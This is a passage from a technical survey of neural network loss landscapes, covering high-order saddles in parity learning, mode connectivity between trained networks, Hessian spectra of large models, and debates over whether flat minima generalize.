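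To remove the influence of the sample, they calculated the population loss exactly for Gaussian inputs in a smaller network, with two units and four parameters, that learned a one-dimensional curve rising in two steps. The surface has three stable outcomes, a segment of duplicated units and two channels. The lowest loss lies at the end of one of the channels, so no finite parameter values attain it. Gradient flow on a finite dataset followed almost the same path as on the population loss. SGD and Adam, a variant with adaptive steps, quickly reached the channels but got stuck near their entrances.

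A channel can lead to the best solution, and a network near its entrance already computes an approximate gated linear unit. In ReLU networks, the training loss has kinks where gradient flow can get stuck. Averaging over the whole distribution removes these kinks, and in at least one example the population loss has a channel. Martinelli and colleagues expect large models to have channels too, but have not yet measured how common channels are in them.

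### A hard target without spurious minima

Some targets are hard for gradient descent to learn for reasons unrelated to local minima. The standard example is the parity of a chosen subset of the input bits, which is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. For the rest of this section, n is the number of input bits, not the number of training examples.

Suppose the target is the parity of an unknown subset of the n input bits. The gradient of the squared loss depends on the target only through its correlation with certain functions of the input. For any one such function with a mean square of 1, the squared correlations with the parities of all 2ⁿ possible subsets add up to at most 1, so the correlation with a typical parity is at most about 2^(−n/2), or one in a million for 40 bits. The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever subset is correct, and it gives very little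 information about which one that is.

Kearns formalized this kind of reasoning in 1998, proving that no method that relies on averages of limited precision can learn the whole class of parities in polynomial time. Furman and colleagues apply this theorem to full-batch gradient descent and cite similar results for SGD with limits on precision and batch size. Because the theorem is about the whole class, it does not show that one known parity, such as the parity of all n bits, is hard to learn from every starting point.

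Deep linear networks cannot express parity, so Furman and colleagues study tree tensor networks, which replace the chain of matrices with a tree. Each node combines the vectors from the nodes below it using a map that is linear in each vector separately, just as the product xy is linear in x and in y. If (1, 0) stands for the bit 0 and (0, 1) for the bit 1, a node can act as any logic gate. For XOR, which outputs 1 when its two input bits differ, the weight for inputs i and j and output k is 1 if k is the XOR of i and j, and 0 otherwise. A balanced tree of n − 1 XOR gates computes the parity of n bits.

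Furman and colleagues prove that if such a network can represent the target, as it can every parity, then every minimum-norm local minimum of the population loss is global. A minimum is minimum-norm if no other parameter setting gives the same function with a smaller sum of squared weights. In the abx network, this requires a and b to have equal magnitude. Furman and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

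The condition is less restrictive than it sounds. Gradient flow on the abx loss keeps a² − b² constant, so weights that start equal in magnitude stay equal in magnitude. In tree networks, gradient flow that starts at minimum norm likewise stays there. Weight decay removes any initial imbalance exponentially fast.

Without the condition, spurious minima exist. Furman and colleagues construct one in a small tree with three branches, where the network has learned two of the three components of its target. To add the missing component, all three branches have to change. If each changes by a small amount m, adding the component lowers the loss by order m³. But the central node also contains six leftover weights that have no effect until the branches change. They turn the same changes into unwanted output, which raises the loss by order m². For small m the increase is larger than the decrease,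 so the point is a local minimum.

If the six leftover weights shrink to zero, the loss stays constant and the squared norm falls from 14 to 8. The network can then add the missing component. Furman and colleagues prove that every non-optimal point has a path like this, along which the loss never rises and eventually falls. Plain gradient descent would not follow such a path from a local minimum, because the gradient there is zero.

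They also prove that every critical point that is not a global minimum is rank-deficient, meaning that the network uses less than its full capacity there. For parity, the point where all the weights equal ½ and the network assigns ½ to both answers on every input is a saddle of order at least n/2.

A saddle has order at least p if, within a small distance r, the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(p+1). A strict saddle has order 1, and the origin of the three-weight chain has order 2. For parity, each of the n/2 lowest nodes takes two bits as input. When all of a node's weights are ½, its output depends on neither bit, and a function that doesn't depend on every bit has no correlation with the parity. All the lowest nodes and the root must therefore change before the output can correlate with the parity, so the loss can fall by at most order r^(n/2+1).

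A particular family of gates brings this back to the linear chain. Let the weight at each gate be (1 + s)/2 for the combinations that XOR allows and (1 − s)/2 for the others. At s = 0 the gate ignores its inputs, and at s = 1 it is an exact XOR. Substituting these gates into the population loss gives

L = (s₁s₂ ⋯ sₙ₋₁ − 1)² / 8.

This is the loss of a deep linear chain with one factor per gate. Near zero, the loss falls as the product of n − 1 small numbers, so the order of the saddle is at most n − 2. Furman and colleagues conjecture that it is exactly n − 2, which they confirmed numerically for 4 and 8 bits.

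### How long it takes to escape

A barrier, a strict saddle and a high-order saddle can each make the loss plateau during training, but the time needed to get past them differs enormously.

A training run can leave a local minimum surrounded by a barrier only if noise pushes it uphill. If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in all directions, the average time to escape grows exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the noise level. This is the Eyring–Kramers law, first developed for chemical reactions. Raising the ratio from 10 to 20 makes the escape take about 22,000 times as long. For SGD, the noise level is roughly proportional to the step size divided by the batch size, so halving the step size doubles the ratio. The law is only a rough guide for SGD because gradient noise is not equally strong in all directions.

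The remaining traps in slightly over-parameterized ReLU students may have low barriers. Huang searched numerically for low-loss paths between copies of the same trap that differ only in the order of their units. When the student and teacher had equal width, the paths crossed clear barriers. When the student had one extra unit, many paths led down to the global minimum. These results suggest that noise could move a training run out of such traps, but Huang treats the searches as exploratory because they depend heavily on numerical details.

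At a saddle, a run can leave without noise if it starts slightly to one side. Let x be the distance along the downhill direction, and suppose that the loss is −x² plus a constant. Gradient flow then moves at speed 2x, and the time from x₀ to 1 is ½ log(1/x₀). If the loss is −x^q with q greater than 2, the speed is q·x^(q−1) and the time is

(x₀^(−(q−2)) − 1) / (q(q − 2)).

The time to escape a saddle therefore depends on the logarithm of the initial displacement if the saddle is strict, and on a power of the displacement if it is high-order. The table compares the two, using x⁹ for the high-order saddle, which is the fastest decrease that the bound for a 16-bit parity allows.

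| Starting distance x₀ | Time when the loss falls as x² | Time when the loss falls as x³ | Time when the loss falls as x⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 3 | 1.6 × 10⁵ |
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 33 | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| 0.001 | 3.5 | 333 | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |

Starting ten times closer adds about 1.2 units of time for a strict saddle, but multiplies the time by ten million in the last column.

The delay can be long even when the run starts well away from the saddle. In the family of parity gates, if every s starts at ½, halfway to the solution, gradient flow on the weights takes about 5,000 units of time for 16 bits and about 150 million for 32 bits. The loss falls throughout, so the path crosses no barrier.

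These times assume no noise. Noise can shorten them by moving a run randomly across nearly flat regions of the loss surface, where the gradient alone would move it slowly. This can save a lot of time when there is a single downhill direction, but it helps less in the parity network, where the random movement has to make many factors large at once.

Furman and colleagues present high-order saddles only as a possible cause of the difficulty with parity. Their bound applies to one saddle for the parity of all the bits, whereas Kearns's theorem concerns parities of an unknown subset, and they do not prove that a typical training run passes near that saddle. Known guarantees that gradient methods escape saddles in polynomial time cover only strict saddles. Anandkumar and Ge showed in 2016 that when saddles need not be strict, even finding a point that qualifies as a minimum up to fourth order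 can be NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

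## Low-loss paths between separately trained networks

Continuous paths of low loss can connect separately trained networks, even though training runs that start from different random weights end far apart in parameter space. Draxler and coauthors and Garipov and coauthors found such paths in 2018, as *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) recounts. Researchers call this mode connectivity, where a mode is a well-trained solution. The paths are evidence against a landscape of isolated low-loss valleys separated by barriers, in which the starting weights would determine which valley a run could reach.

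### Barriers along a path

A path from w₀ to w₁ is a continuous curve γ(t) in parameter space with γ(0) = w₀ and γ(1) = w₁. The barrier along the path is its highest loss minus the average loss of its two ends:

max L(γ(t)) − ½[L(w₀) + L(w₁)], with the maximum over t from 0 to 1.

The barrier between two solutions is the lowest value over all paths between them. Any known path therefore gives only an upper bound on the barrier, and failing to find a low-loss path does not prove that a barrier exists. A sublevel set is connected if any two of its points can be joined by a path inside the set. The same definitions apply to the training loss L_n.

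In the abx network with c = 1, the loss along a path between two minima depends on the path chosen. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) lie on the same branch of the hyperbola ab = 1 and give the same function. The loss stays at zero along the hyperbola, but on the straight line between the two points it reaches 0.32 at the midpoint (1.25, 1.25), where ab is 1.56.

### Widths that depend on the number of examples

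*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proved that every sublevel set of the training loss is connected if the first hidden layer has at least 2n units, where n is the number of training examples. The theorem covers deep, fully connected networks with any convex loss, such as the squared loss or cross-entropy. The later layers must get narrower towards the output, and the activation must be piecewise linear and strictly increasing, like leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of replacing them with zero. For ordinary ReLU, Nguyen's proof needs 2n units in every hidden layer.

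Two years later, Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, lowered the requirement for the first layer from 2n to n + 1. For a network with one hidden layer, the proof moves one network towards another as follows:

1. Evaluate every hidden unit on the n training examples, which gives a list of n numbers per unit.
2. With n + 1 units, at least one list is a linear combination of the others.
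3. Shift that unit's output weight onto the others in matching proportions. The training outputs stay the same, and the unit becomes silent.
4. Let the silent unit copy another unit and take over its output weight. The copied unit is now silent and can move to the input weights it has in the other network.
5. Repeat until the two networks have the same hidden units. The training loss is then a convex function of the output weights, so it never rises above the higher end on the straight line that remains.

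This resembles swapping two units using a spare one, but here the unit is spare only on the training examples. On a new input, the linear relation in step 2 usually fails, so step 3 changes the output. The training loss stays constant during these moves, but the population loss can rise by any amount.

*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* cites Nguyen's 2019 theorem and attributes the connected valleys to the network's symmetries. That explanation does not fit the proof well, because a symmetry preserves the function on every input.

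With only n units, connectivity can fail. Suppose a network with two hidden units, two outputs and no output bias is trained on two examples labelled (1, 0) and (0, 1). It can fit both labels only if the 2 × 2 matrix of its hidden activations on the examples is invertible. Exchanging the units swaps the matrix's columns and reverses the sign of its determinant, so the determinant must be zero somewhere on any path between the two arrangements. At that point the network's outputs on the two examples are proportional to each other, and the squared error, averaged over the examples, is at least ½. Nguyen's general counterexample needs at least as many outputs as hidden units, so it does not show that ordinary classifiers of width n have such barriers.

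These widths are much larger than those used in practice. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, the 2021 theorem requires 50,001 units in the first layer. That layer alone would have about 154 million parameters, because each unit connects to all 3,072 pixel values of an image.

More data makes the condition harder to meet. A network with 1,000 units in its first layer satisfies it for up to 999 examples. The population loss is the limit of L_n as n grows, and in that limit no finite width is enough.

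### Widths that depend on the function class

Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, use a condition that can also hold for the population loss. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit computes a function σ(v·x) of the input x. Venturi and colleagues take the largest number of these functions, over all choices of v, that are linearly independent on the inputs the data distribution can produce. If the hidden layer has at least that many units, L has no spurious valleys, so from any starting point some path leads to a global minimum without going uphill.

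The number of hidden units needed is easy to count for quadratic units, where σ(z) = z². With k inputs, (v·x)² is a linear combination of the k(k + 1)/2 products xᵢxⱼ. Ten inputs give 55 products, so 55 hidden units are enough, however many examples there are. With the squared loss and one output, Venturi and colleagues reduce this to 2k + 1, or 21 units for ten inputs.

If the distribution consists of n training examples, the count is at most n, so a width of n is enough for the theorem to apply to the training loss. As examples are added, the count stops growing at 55 for quadratic units with ten inputs, but grows without limit for ReLU units. When the inputs come from a continuous distribution, the count is finite only for polynomial activations. Venturi and colleagues remark that the training-loss version illustrates the danger of studying very wide networks on a finite sample, because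 its proof does not use the structure that matters for the population loss.

| Result | Loss | Units needed | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen, 2019 | Training | n in one hidden layer | No spurious valleys | 50,000 for CIFAR10 |
| Nguyen, 2021 | Training | n + 1 in the first hidden layer | Connected sublevel sets | 50,001 for CIFAR10 |
| Venturi and colleagues | Population | The dimension of the function class | No spurious valleys | 55 for quadratic units with ten inputs |
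| Venturi and colleagues, squared loss | Population | More than twice that dimension | Connected sublevel sets | 111 for the same units |

A surface without spurious valleys can still have several separate valleys, as long as each contains a global minimum. The two branches of the abx surface are an example. A surface cannot have separate valleys if all its sublevel sets are connected.

Venturi and colleagues prove that for ReLU, softplus and sigmoid networks of any width, some data distribution gives the population loss spurious valleys from which every path to a global minimum must climb arbitrarily high. This is a worst-case result, because the distribution may be chosen after the width. They also show that for ReLU-like units with random input weights and a smooth enough target, a descending path usually leads from the starting point to within roughly 1/p of the lowest possible loss,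 where p is the width. This path changes only the output weights, so it does not describe ordinary training.

Connected sublevel sets also do not ensure that gradient descent succeeds. Nguyen draws a surface on which every sublevel set is connected, yet gradient descent from a bad starting point diverges to infinity while the loss approaches a value above the minimum.

### Finding curved paths

Since the theorems do not cover networks of practical size, the evidence there comes from searches. Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, describe the method of Garipov and coauthors, which fits a Bézier curve between the two networks. With one adjustable point θ, the curve is

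γ(t) = (1 − t)²w₀ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₁.

Here θ is a complete set of network parameters. The endpoints stay fixed while gradient descent on θ lowers the average loss along the curve. In the abx example, moving θ to (0.75, 0.75) reduces the highest loss on the path between (2, ½) and (½, 2) from 0.32 to 0.0002. A path of two straight segments is often also enough.

According to *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), low-loss paths connect independently trained ResNet, VGG and DenseNet image classifiers on CIFAR10. But *Connecting Independently Trained Modes* reports that one early search method had been validated only on solutions close together in parameter space and that another did not reliably connect independently trained ones. Its method, Low-Loss Path Finding, works on a broader range of architectures. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) extends the evidence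 to generative models and to contrastive models, which learn to give related inputs similar representations.

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions* applied Low-Loss Path Finding to networks that had learned addition modulo 97. The loss along the path stayed below 0.0015 and the accuracy above 99.85%, with little variation over ten repetitions. The paper therefore conjectures that all parameter settings with a loss below 0.0015 form one connected region.

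Ten successes are modest support for that. If 5% of training runs ended in a separate region, both networks of a random pair would still lie in the same region 90.5% of the time, and ten independent pairs would all be connected with a probability of 37%. Testing pairs of trained networks also cannot reveal regions that training never reaches.

Barriers remain between some separately trained networks. Yang and colleagues trained thousands of models, varying their size, the batch size and the quality of the labels, and measured barriers mostly in the training error, the share of training examples that a network gets wrong. Small networks and networks trained on partly random labels often had high barriers between them, even in some settings where every run reached a low training loss. In their main experiment, with ResNet18 on CIFAR10, test accuracy improved markedly only in the settings where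 the barriers had disappeared. Having enough units and clean data could both remove the barriers and improve accuracy, so the result does not show that connectivity itself improves accuracy.

### Straight paths

The straight line between two independently trained networks usually crosses a barrier of high loss. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* lists two exceptions. The first is networks branched from a common, partly trained network, which Frankle and coauthors found can be joined by a straight low-loss path. This is plausibly because the hidden units have begun to specialize before the split, so each unit plays a similar role in both copies. The second is very simple cases, such as the small LeNet-5 network trained on handwritten digits, where even independent runs are often linearly connected.

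The other situation arises when someone first reorders one network's hidden units to match the other's, as Entezari and coauthors proposed. For example, suppose the target is max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), with independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1, and two ReLU networks reproduce it exactly but have their two units in opposite order. Halfway between them, both units have input weights (½, ½), and the network outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂). This is correct when the inputs have the same sign, but when the signs differ, the error equals the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|. The population loss at the midpoint is therefore ½ − 1/π, or about 0.18. Swapping the two units in one network makes the networks' weights identical, so the barrier is zero.

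Matching the units of two independently trained networks can make the networks similar, but not identical. Weight matching, one common method, looks for the pairing of units that maximizes the total overlap between their weights. For a single layer, this is a linear assignment problem, which a computer can solve without trying every pairing.

Matching also works best on wide networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) cites earlier work in which ResNet-20, an image classifier, had to be 32 times its normal width before matching gave a straight low-loss path. The paper also reports that when networks were wide enough, their average performed well without any reordering, provided that the output scores were multiplied by a constant to recalibrate the softmax temperature.

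Its explanation is that each layer of the averaged network outputs a weighted sum of the two original layers' outputs, so the averaged network behaves like an ensemble of the two. The calibrated networks do not lie on the straight line itself, because multiplying the scores by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by that constant.

### Transformers

Reordering units is not enough for transformers, because attention heads also have continuous symmetries. The abx network is a small example of the same problem. Reordering can't remove the barrier of 0.32 between (2, ½) and (½, 2), since each network has only one hidden unit, but rescaling both to (1, 1) does.

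*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) found that barriers can persist between transformers even after their units are permuted to match. By aligning the networks with a richer class of symmetries, it found straight paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained Vision Transformers, which classify images, and between independently trained GPT-2 language models. It describes these as the first such results for either kind of model. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the largest language models.

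Many recent language models use mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token to a few of several subnetworks. Both the experts and the hidden units inside them can appear in any order. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) therefore matches in two stages:

- It pairs the experts by comparing their Gram matrices. These are sums over the hidden units, so they do not depend on the order of the units.
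- It then matches the hidden units within each pair of experts.

After this alignment, loss was consistently low along the straight paths between fine-tuned models. The main experiments replaced the feedforward block with experts in only the first layer and compared three pairs of models per setting, so they give limited evidence about networks with experts throughout.

### Solutions found by SGD and by L-BFGS

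The optimizer affects how well separate solutions connect. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, compared SGD with L-BFGS, which chooses the direction of each step using the curvature of the loss, estimated from recent gradients. They trained four small networks on the MNIST handwritten digits: a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a recurrent network and an autoencoder, which compresses images and reconstructs them. They ran each optimizer from 75 random starts per network and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss. From each run they took the weights at the lowest training loss and those at the lowest test loss.

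To connect two solutions, their FourierPathFinder adds ten sine waves to the straight line:

γ(t) = t·w₁ + (1 − t)·w₀ + b₁ sin(πt) + … + b₁₀ sin(10πt).

Every sine is zero at t = 0 and t = 1, so the ends of the path stay fixed. Each coefficient b is a vector with one entry per network parameter. The autoencoder has 52,224 parameters, so its ten coefficient vectors contain 522,240 numbers to optimize. The search minimizes the total loss at 50 points along the path plus a small penalty on the squared lengths of the steps between them. On a test surface with two parameters, it reduced the highest loss on the path from 1.10 to about 0.65.

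Yu and Morozov then connected 300 random pairs from each set of solutions and recorded the highest training and test losses on each path. For every network except the autoencoder, these maxima were lower between SGD solutions than between L-BFGS solutions. The test loss estimates the population loss. The L-BFGS solutions themselves had much lower training losses, so the difference in training loss would be even larger if measured as the rise above the path's endpoints.

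Two features of the comparison weaken the conclusion that L-BFGS minima are more isolated. First, L-BFGS solutions lie farther apart, so the penalty on step length affects their paths more, and the search may end farther from the best path. Second, SGD used random batches of 64 images while L-BFGS used the whole training set, so SGD's lower barriers could come from gradient noise rather than from how the optimizers use curvature. Overfitting alone does not explain the higher L-BFGS barriers, because longer training raised them in only two of the four networks, although three overfitted.

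### Equal loss with different behaviour

A path of constant population loss can join networks that rely on different features. In the earlier model u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ with two coinciding inputs, L is zero on the whole line from (1, 0), which uses only x₁, to (0, 1), which uses only x₂. But the two ends perform very differently once the inputs become independent.

Networks can also differ on inputs that do occur in the training distribution, if these are rare. With the squared loss, L equals the noise in the labels plus the mean squared distance between the network's output and the average label for each input. If two networks each have a loss ε above the noise level, their outputs differ by at most 4ε in mean square over the whole distribution. On a kind of input that makes up a share q of the data, however, the mean squared difference can be as large as 4ε/q. For example, suppose one network's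 output is too high by 1 on one input in 1,000, the other's is too low by 1 on the same inputs, and both are correct on all other inputs. Each network then has an excess loss of only 0.001, but their outputs differ by 2 on those rare inputs.

Yang and colleagues compared the outputs of separately trained networks on blends of training images, using a correlation-like similarity score. Among settings with low training loss, low curvature and good connectivity, some produced networks with similar outputs and others did not. Wider networks gave more similar outputs, and test accuracy was best where the outputs were similar. A low-loss path between two networks is therefore poor evidence that they respond alike to unfamiliar inputs, although the score does not identify which features the networks used.

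A loss barrier on the straight line between two networks is poor evidence that they behave differently, unless the symmetries have first been removed. The two ReLU networks with exchanged units give identical outputs on every input, yet the barrier between them is 0.18.

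## Curvature and the claim that flat minima generalize

An old proposal is to choose, among networks that fit the training set equally well, one at a flat minimum, around which the training loss L_n rises only slowly. Researchers usually measure sharpness, the opposite of flatness, by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, though some use the trace (the sum of all the eigenvalues). Testing the proposal requires measuring these quantities in networks with millions of parameters.

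### Measuring curvature without forming the Hessian

A network with 10 million parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁴ entries, too many to store. But two gradients are enough to estimate the product of the Hessian H with any single vector v:

Hv ≈ [∇L_n(w + εv) − ∇L_n(w − εv)] / (2ε).

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, use this formula for models too large for one processor. The Lanczos method turns such products into an estimate of the whole spectrum:

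1. Start from a random vector of length 1.
2. Multiply by H repeatedly, each time removing the components along the earlier vectors, until there are m vectors at right angles to one another.
3. Written in terms of these m vectors, H becomes a small m × m matrix.
4. Each eigenvalue of the small matrix represents a group of eigenvalues of H. The squared first entry of its eigenvector estimates the group's share of the total number.

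The last step works because a random vector has, on average, the same squared component along every eigenvector of H. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, checked the method on a network with 15,910 parameters, small enough to calculate the density exactly. The area between the estimated and exact density curves was about 0.0012, compared with an area of 1 under each curve. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, running the method from one random start took about half as long as training the network.

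The choice of ε affects the result, because the formula gives the average curvature over a segment of length 2ε rather than the curvature at a point. In a language model with 160 million parameters, Granziol and Juarev found clearly separate large eigenvalues for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. The spectrum looked like that of a random matrix at 10⁻² and also at 10⁻⁵, where rounding errors are larger.

### Many small eigenvalues and a few large ones

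Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, computed exact Hessian spectra for networks with about 5,000 parameters. After training, most eigenvalues were close to zero and a few were much larger. They then trained networks on points from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters, one class per cluster, and the number of large eigenvalues matched the number of classes. Some eigenvalues stayed negative even after the loss had stopped falling noticeably, so the networks were not exactly at minima.

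*The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) questioned whether this pattern would hold in networks thousands of times larger. Ghorbani and colleagues found many, but not all, of the same features in image classifiers with more than 10 million parameters. Large negative eigenvalues dominated at the start but disappeared within the first 1% of training. The large positive outliers were almost absent in networks with batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance over each batch.

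The split of the Hessian into two parts explains some of this. For a network with one output, the Hessian of L_n is the average over the training examples of

ℓ″ · ∇f∇fᵀ + ℓ′ · ∇²f,

where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. The average of the first term is the Gauss–Newton matrix. As in the earlier count for networks that fit every example, it has at least d − n zero eigenvalues. If examples of the same class also have similar gradients, the n directions in which the examples curve the loss nearly collapse into one per class, which would explain the number of large eigenvalues.

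But the number of examples cannot explain all the small eigenvalues. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, notes that they remain when examples far outnumber parameters and also appear in the Hessian of the population loss. He explains them by comparing the trained network with a nearby, more symmetric version of the problem, in which symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be zero and others to be equal. Returning to the original problem breaks the symmetry, so the zeros become a cluster near zero and, for k classes, one eigenvalue that occurs k − 1 times splits into k − 1 separate outliers. Arjevani analyzes ReLU networks with three layers of weights in detail and only sketches the extension to transformers.

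### Spectra of language models

In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 168 million parameters on 3 billion tokens. They estimated its Hessian from 10 million tokens and found no significant difference when they used 100 million, so the estimate should be close to the population Hessian. With 1,200 Lanczos steps, they could resolve eigenvalues about a million times smaller than the largest.

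At small and medium batch sizes, the spectrum had a head of about 8,192 large eigenvalues, one for each token in the vocabulary. This resembles the pattern in classifiers, since predicting the next token is a classification task with one class per token. The eigenvectors for these large eigenvalues lay mostly in the last layer, which computes each token's score.

Below the head, the i-th largest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix was roughly proportional to i^(−0.96). A histogram of such a spectrum has a tall spike near zero even if no eigenvalue is exactly zero. Because this decay is so close to 1/i, the eigenvalues ranked from 100,000 to 1 million add up to nearly as much as those ranked from 1 million to 10 million. The small eigenvalues can therefore contribute a lot to the trace without affecting the largest eigenvalue, so these two common measures of sharpness may rank networks differently.

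The eigenvalues of the full Hessian decayed more slowly, with an exponent of about 0.65, and some were negative. Granziol and Juarev also found large negative eigenvalues in an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. However, they used only ten Lanczos steps and did not know the model's training data, so they call the plot "only indicative".

Even so, a convex quadratic approximation can describe late training well. Meterez and colleagues replaced the loss with such an approximation at saved points of a run and continued training on it. An approximation made 90% of the way through the run predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% for at least another 8.4% of the training budget, compared with at most 0.3% for one made 10% of the way through.

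### Curvature as sensitivity of the predictions

For a network that outputs probabilities, curvature measures how quickly its predictions change. Let p(y | x; w) be the probability that the network gives to label y, and let the loss be the log loss, −log p. If s is the gradient of log p, then the Hessian of the loss on one example is

ssᵀ − (∇²p)/p.

Suppose the target is realizable, so that p is the true probability of each label at the population minimum w*. Averaging the second term over the labels multiplies it by p and leaves the sum of ∇²p over all labels. Since the probabilities always add up to 1, that sum is zero. At w*, therefore,

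Hessian of L = E[ssᵀ] = F,

where F is the Fisher information matrix. A small step δ raises L by about ½E[(s·δ)²], so the flat directions of L at w* are those in which the predicted probabilities do not change to first order.

The abx network is an example if its labels are cx plus Gaussian noise of variance ½, because the log loss is then (y − abx)² plus a constant. Its Fisher matrix is the term of the Hessian that does not vanish when ab = c.

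The Hessian of the training loss can differ from F. It may have extra zero eigenvalues if there are few examples, and sampling error can make some eigenvalues negative. For example, if c = 1 but a sample with inputs of ±1 gives a fitted value of 0.9, the Hessian of L_n at (1, 1) has eigenvalues 4.2 and −0.2, while the Hessian of L has eigenvalues 4 and 0.

Memorization can cause a much larger difference. In the earlier example, a passage has two equally likely continuations. If the network's output z gives the first one a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the curvature of the log loss with respect to z is p(1 − p). At the population minimum, p is ½ and the curvature is 0.25. A network that has memorized the first continuation with p = 0.99 has a curvature of about 0.01, which makes it about 25 times flatter even though its population loss is much higher.

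### The argument for flat minima

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) separates the claim that flat minima generalize better from the claim that gradient descent tends to find them. The usual argument for the first claim treats L as a copy of L_n that has shifted sideways by a random amount. If the shift has variance s² in every direction, the average loss at the old minimum rises by about

½s² · tr(H),

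where tr(H) is the trace. For s = 0.05, the rise is 0.005 if the trace is 4 and 0.5 if the trace is 400.

In the 1990s, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber connected flatness with simplicity, as *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) recounts. A network at a flat minimum has a short description because a few digits per weight are enough to preserve its performance. Rounding a weight to the nearest multiple of q raises the loss by hq²/24 on average, where h is the curvature. If h is a quarter as large, q can double for the same rise in loss, which saves one bit per weight.

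Keskar and coauthors later supplied evidence from training. According to Sagun and colleagues, Keskar's group found that small batches led to wider minima and slightly better generalization than large batches, with similar training accuracy.

The argument's weak point is that the shift may depend on the curvature. Suppose the earlier one-parameter model with random labels of +1 or −1 outputs kw instead of w, where k is a fixed constant. The curvature of the population loss is then 2k², but the average excess loss after fitting n examples is still 1/n for every k. Higher curvature makes any given error in w add more to the loss, but it also makes the error smaller, and the two effects cancel.

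The Fisher identity extends this result to any regular model with log loss, a realizable target and many more examples than parameters. Take a direction with curvature h. Because F is also the covariance of the gradient, the slope of L_n at w* has a typical size of √(h/n) in that direction. This moves the minimum by 1/√(hn) and raises L by ½h · 1/(hn) = 1/(2n). Each curved direction therefore costs the same on average, however steep it is. Fewer curved directions would still help, but making them less steep would not. (Deep networks usually violate the assumptions, so this does not disprove the claim for them.)

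PAC-Bayes bounds do not need the assumption of a random shift. Instead, they add noise to the trained weights ŵ and bound the average population loss of the noisy networks. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, as soft-error does, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s in every weight. Then with a probability of at least 95% over the training set,

average L ≤ average L_n + √([‖ŵ − w₀‖²/(2s²) + log(40√n)] / (2n)).

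Both averages are over the noise, and w₀ is any point fixed before seeing the data, such as the starting weights. More noise shrinks the square root but raises the average of L_n by about ½s² · tr(H), so a flat minimum allows a better compromise. For 50,000 examples, zero training loss and a distance of 10 between ŵ and w₀, the best choice of s gives a bound of about 0.26 if the trace is 10. If the trace is 1,000, the bound is about 1.2, which gives no information because the loss can never exceed 1. The sharper network may still generalize well. (Choosing s after seeing the data adds a small term to the bound.)

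Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, prove a related bound for language models with rounded weights. The bound includes the rise in training loss caused by rounding, which directly measures flatness. In their example, with 3 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight, the population loss of the rounded and slightly smoothed model is at most about 1.8 nats per token above the original training loss. Rounding accounts for only 0.1 nats of this. The largest term grows by about 0.4 nats with each additional bit per weight, so a model flat enough to need fewer bits would get a tighter bound. But the bound is loose, because the actual gap between population and training loss is usually tiny when training makes few passes over the text, as Finzi and colleagues note.

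### The same function at any sharpness

In 2017, Dinh and coauthors raised a different objection, that one can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. In the abx network, every point on the hyperbola ab = 1 gives the same function, but the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian there is 2(a² + b²) = 2(a² + 1/a²), which grows without bound as a increases.

| a | b | Largest eigenvalue | Average rise in loss from weight noise with s = 0.1 |
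|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 200 | 1.00 |

All three networks compute f(x) = x, so they have the same loss on any data. Rescaling a ReLU unit in a larger network can likewise change the sharpness without changing the function. Sharpness still measures how precisely the weights must be set, and the last column shows that the third network needs much more precise weights than the first. But that difference does not affect the population loss at the exact weights.

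Sharpness can grow without limit on the hyperbola, but it cannot fall below 4. For a general slope c, the lowest value of 2(a² + b²) with ab = c is 4|c|, reached when a and b have equal magnitude. One reply to Dinh and coauthors is therefore to remove the symmetry by balancing the weights in this way before comparing networks.

Another reply is to perturb each weight in proportion to its size. If a becomes a(1 + u) and b becomes b(1 + v), where u and v are independent with mean 0 and variance s², the loss rises on average by about 2c²s² at every point of the hyperbola ab = c, so the rise no longer depends on how c is split between the two weights.

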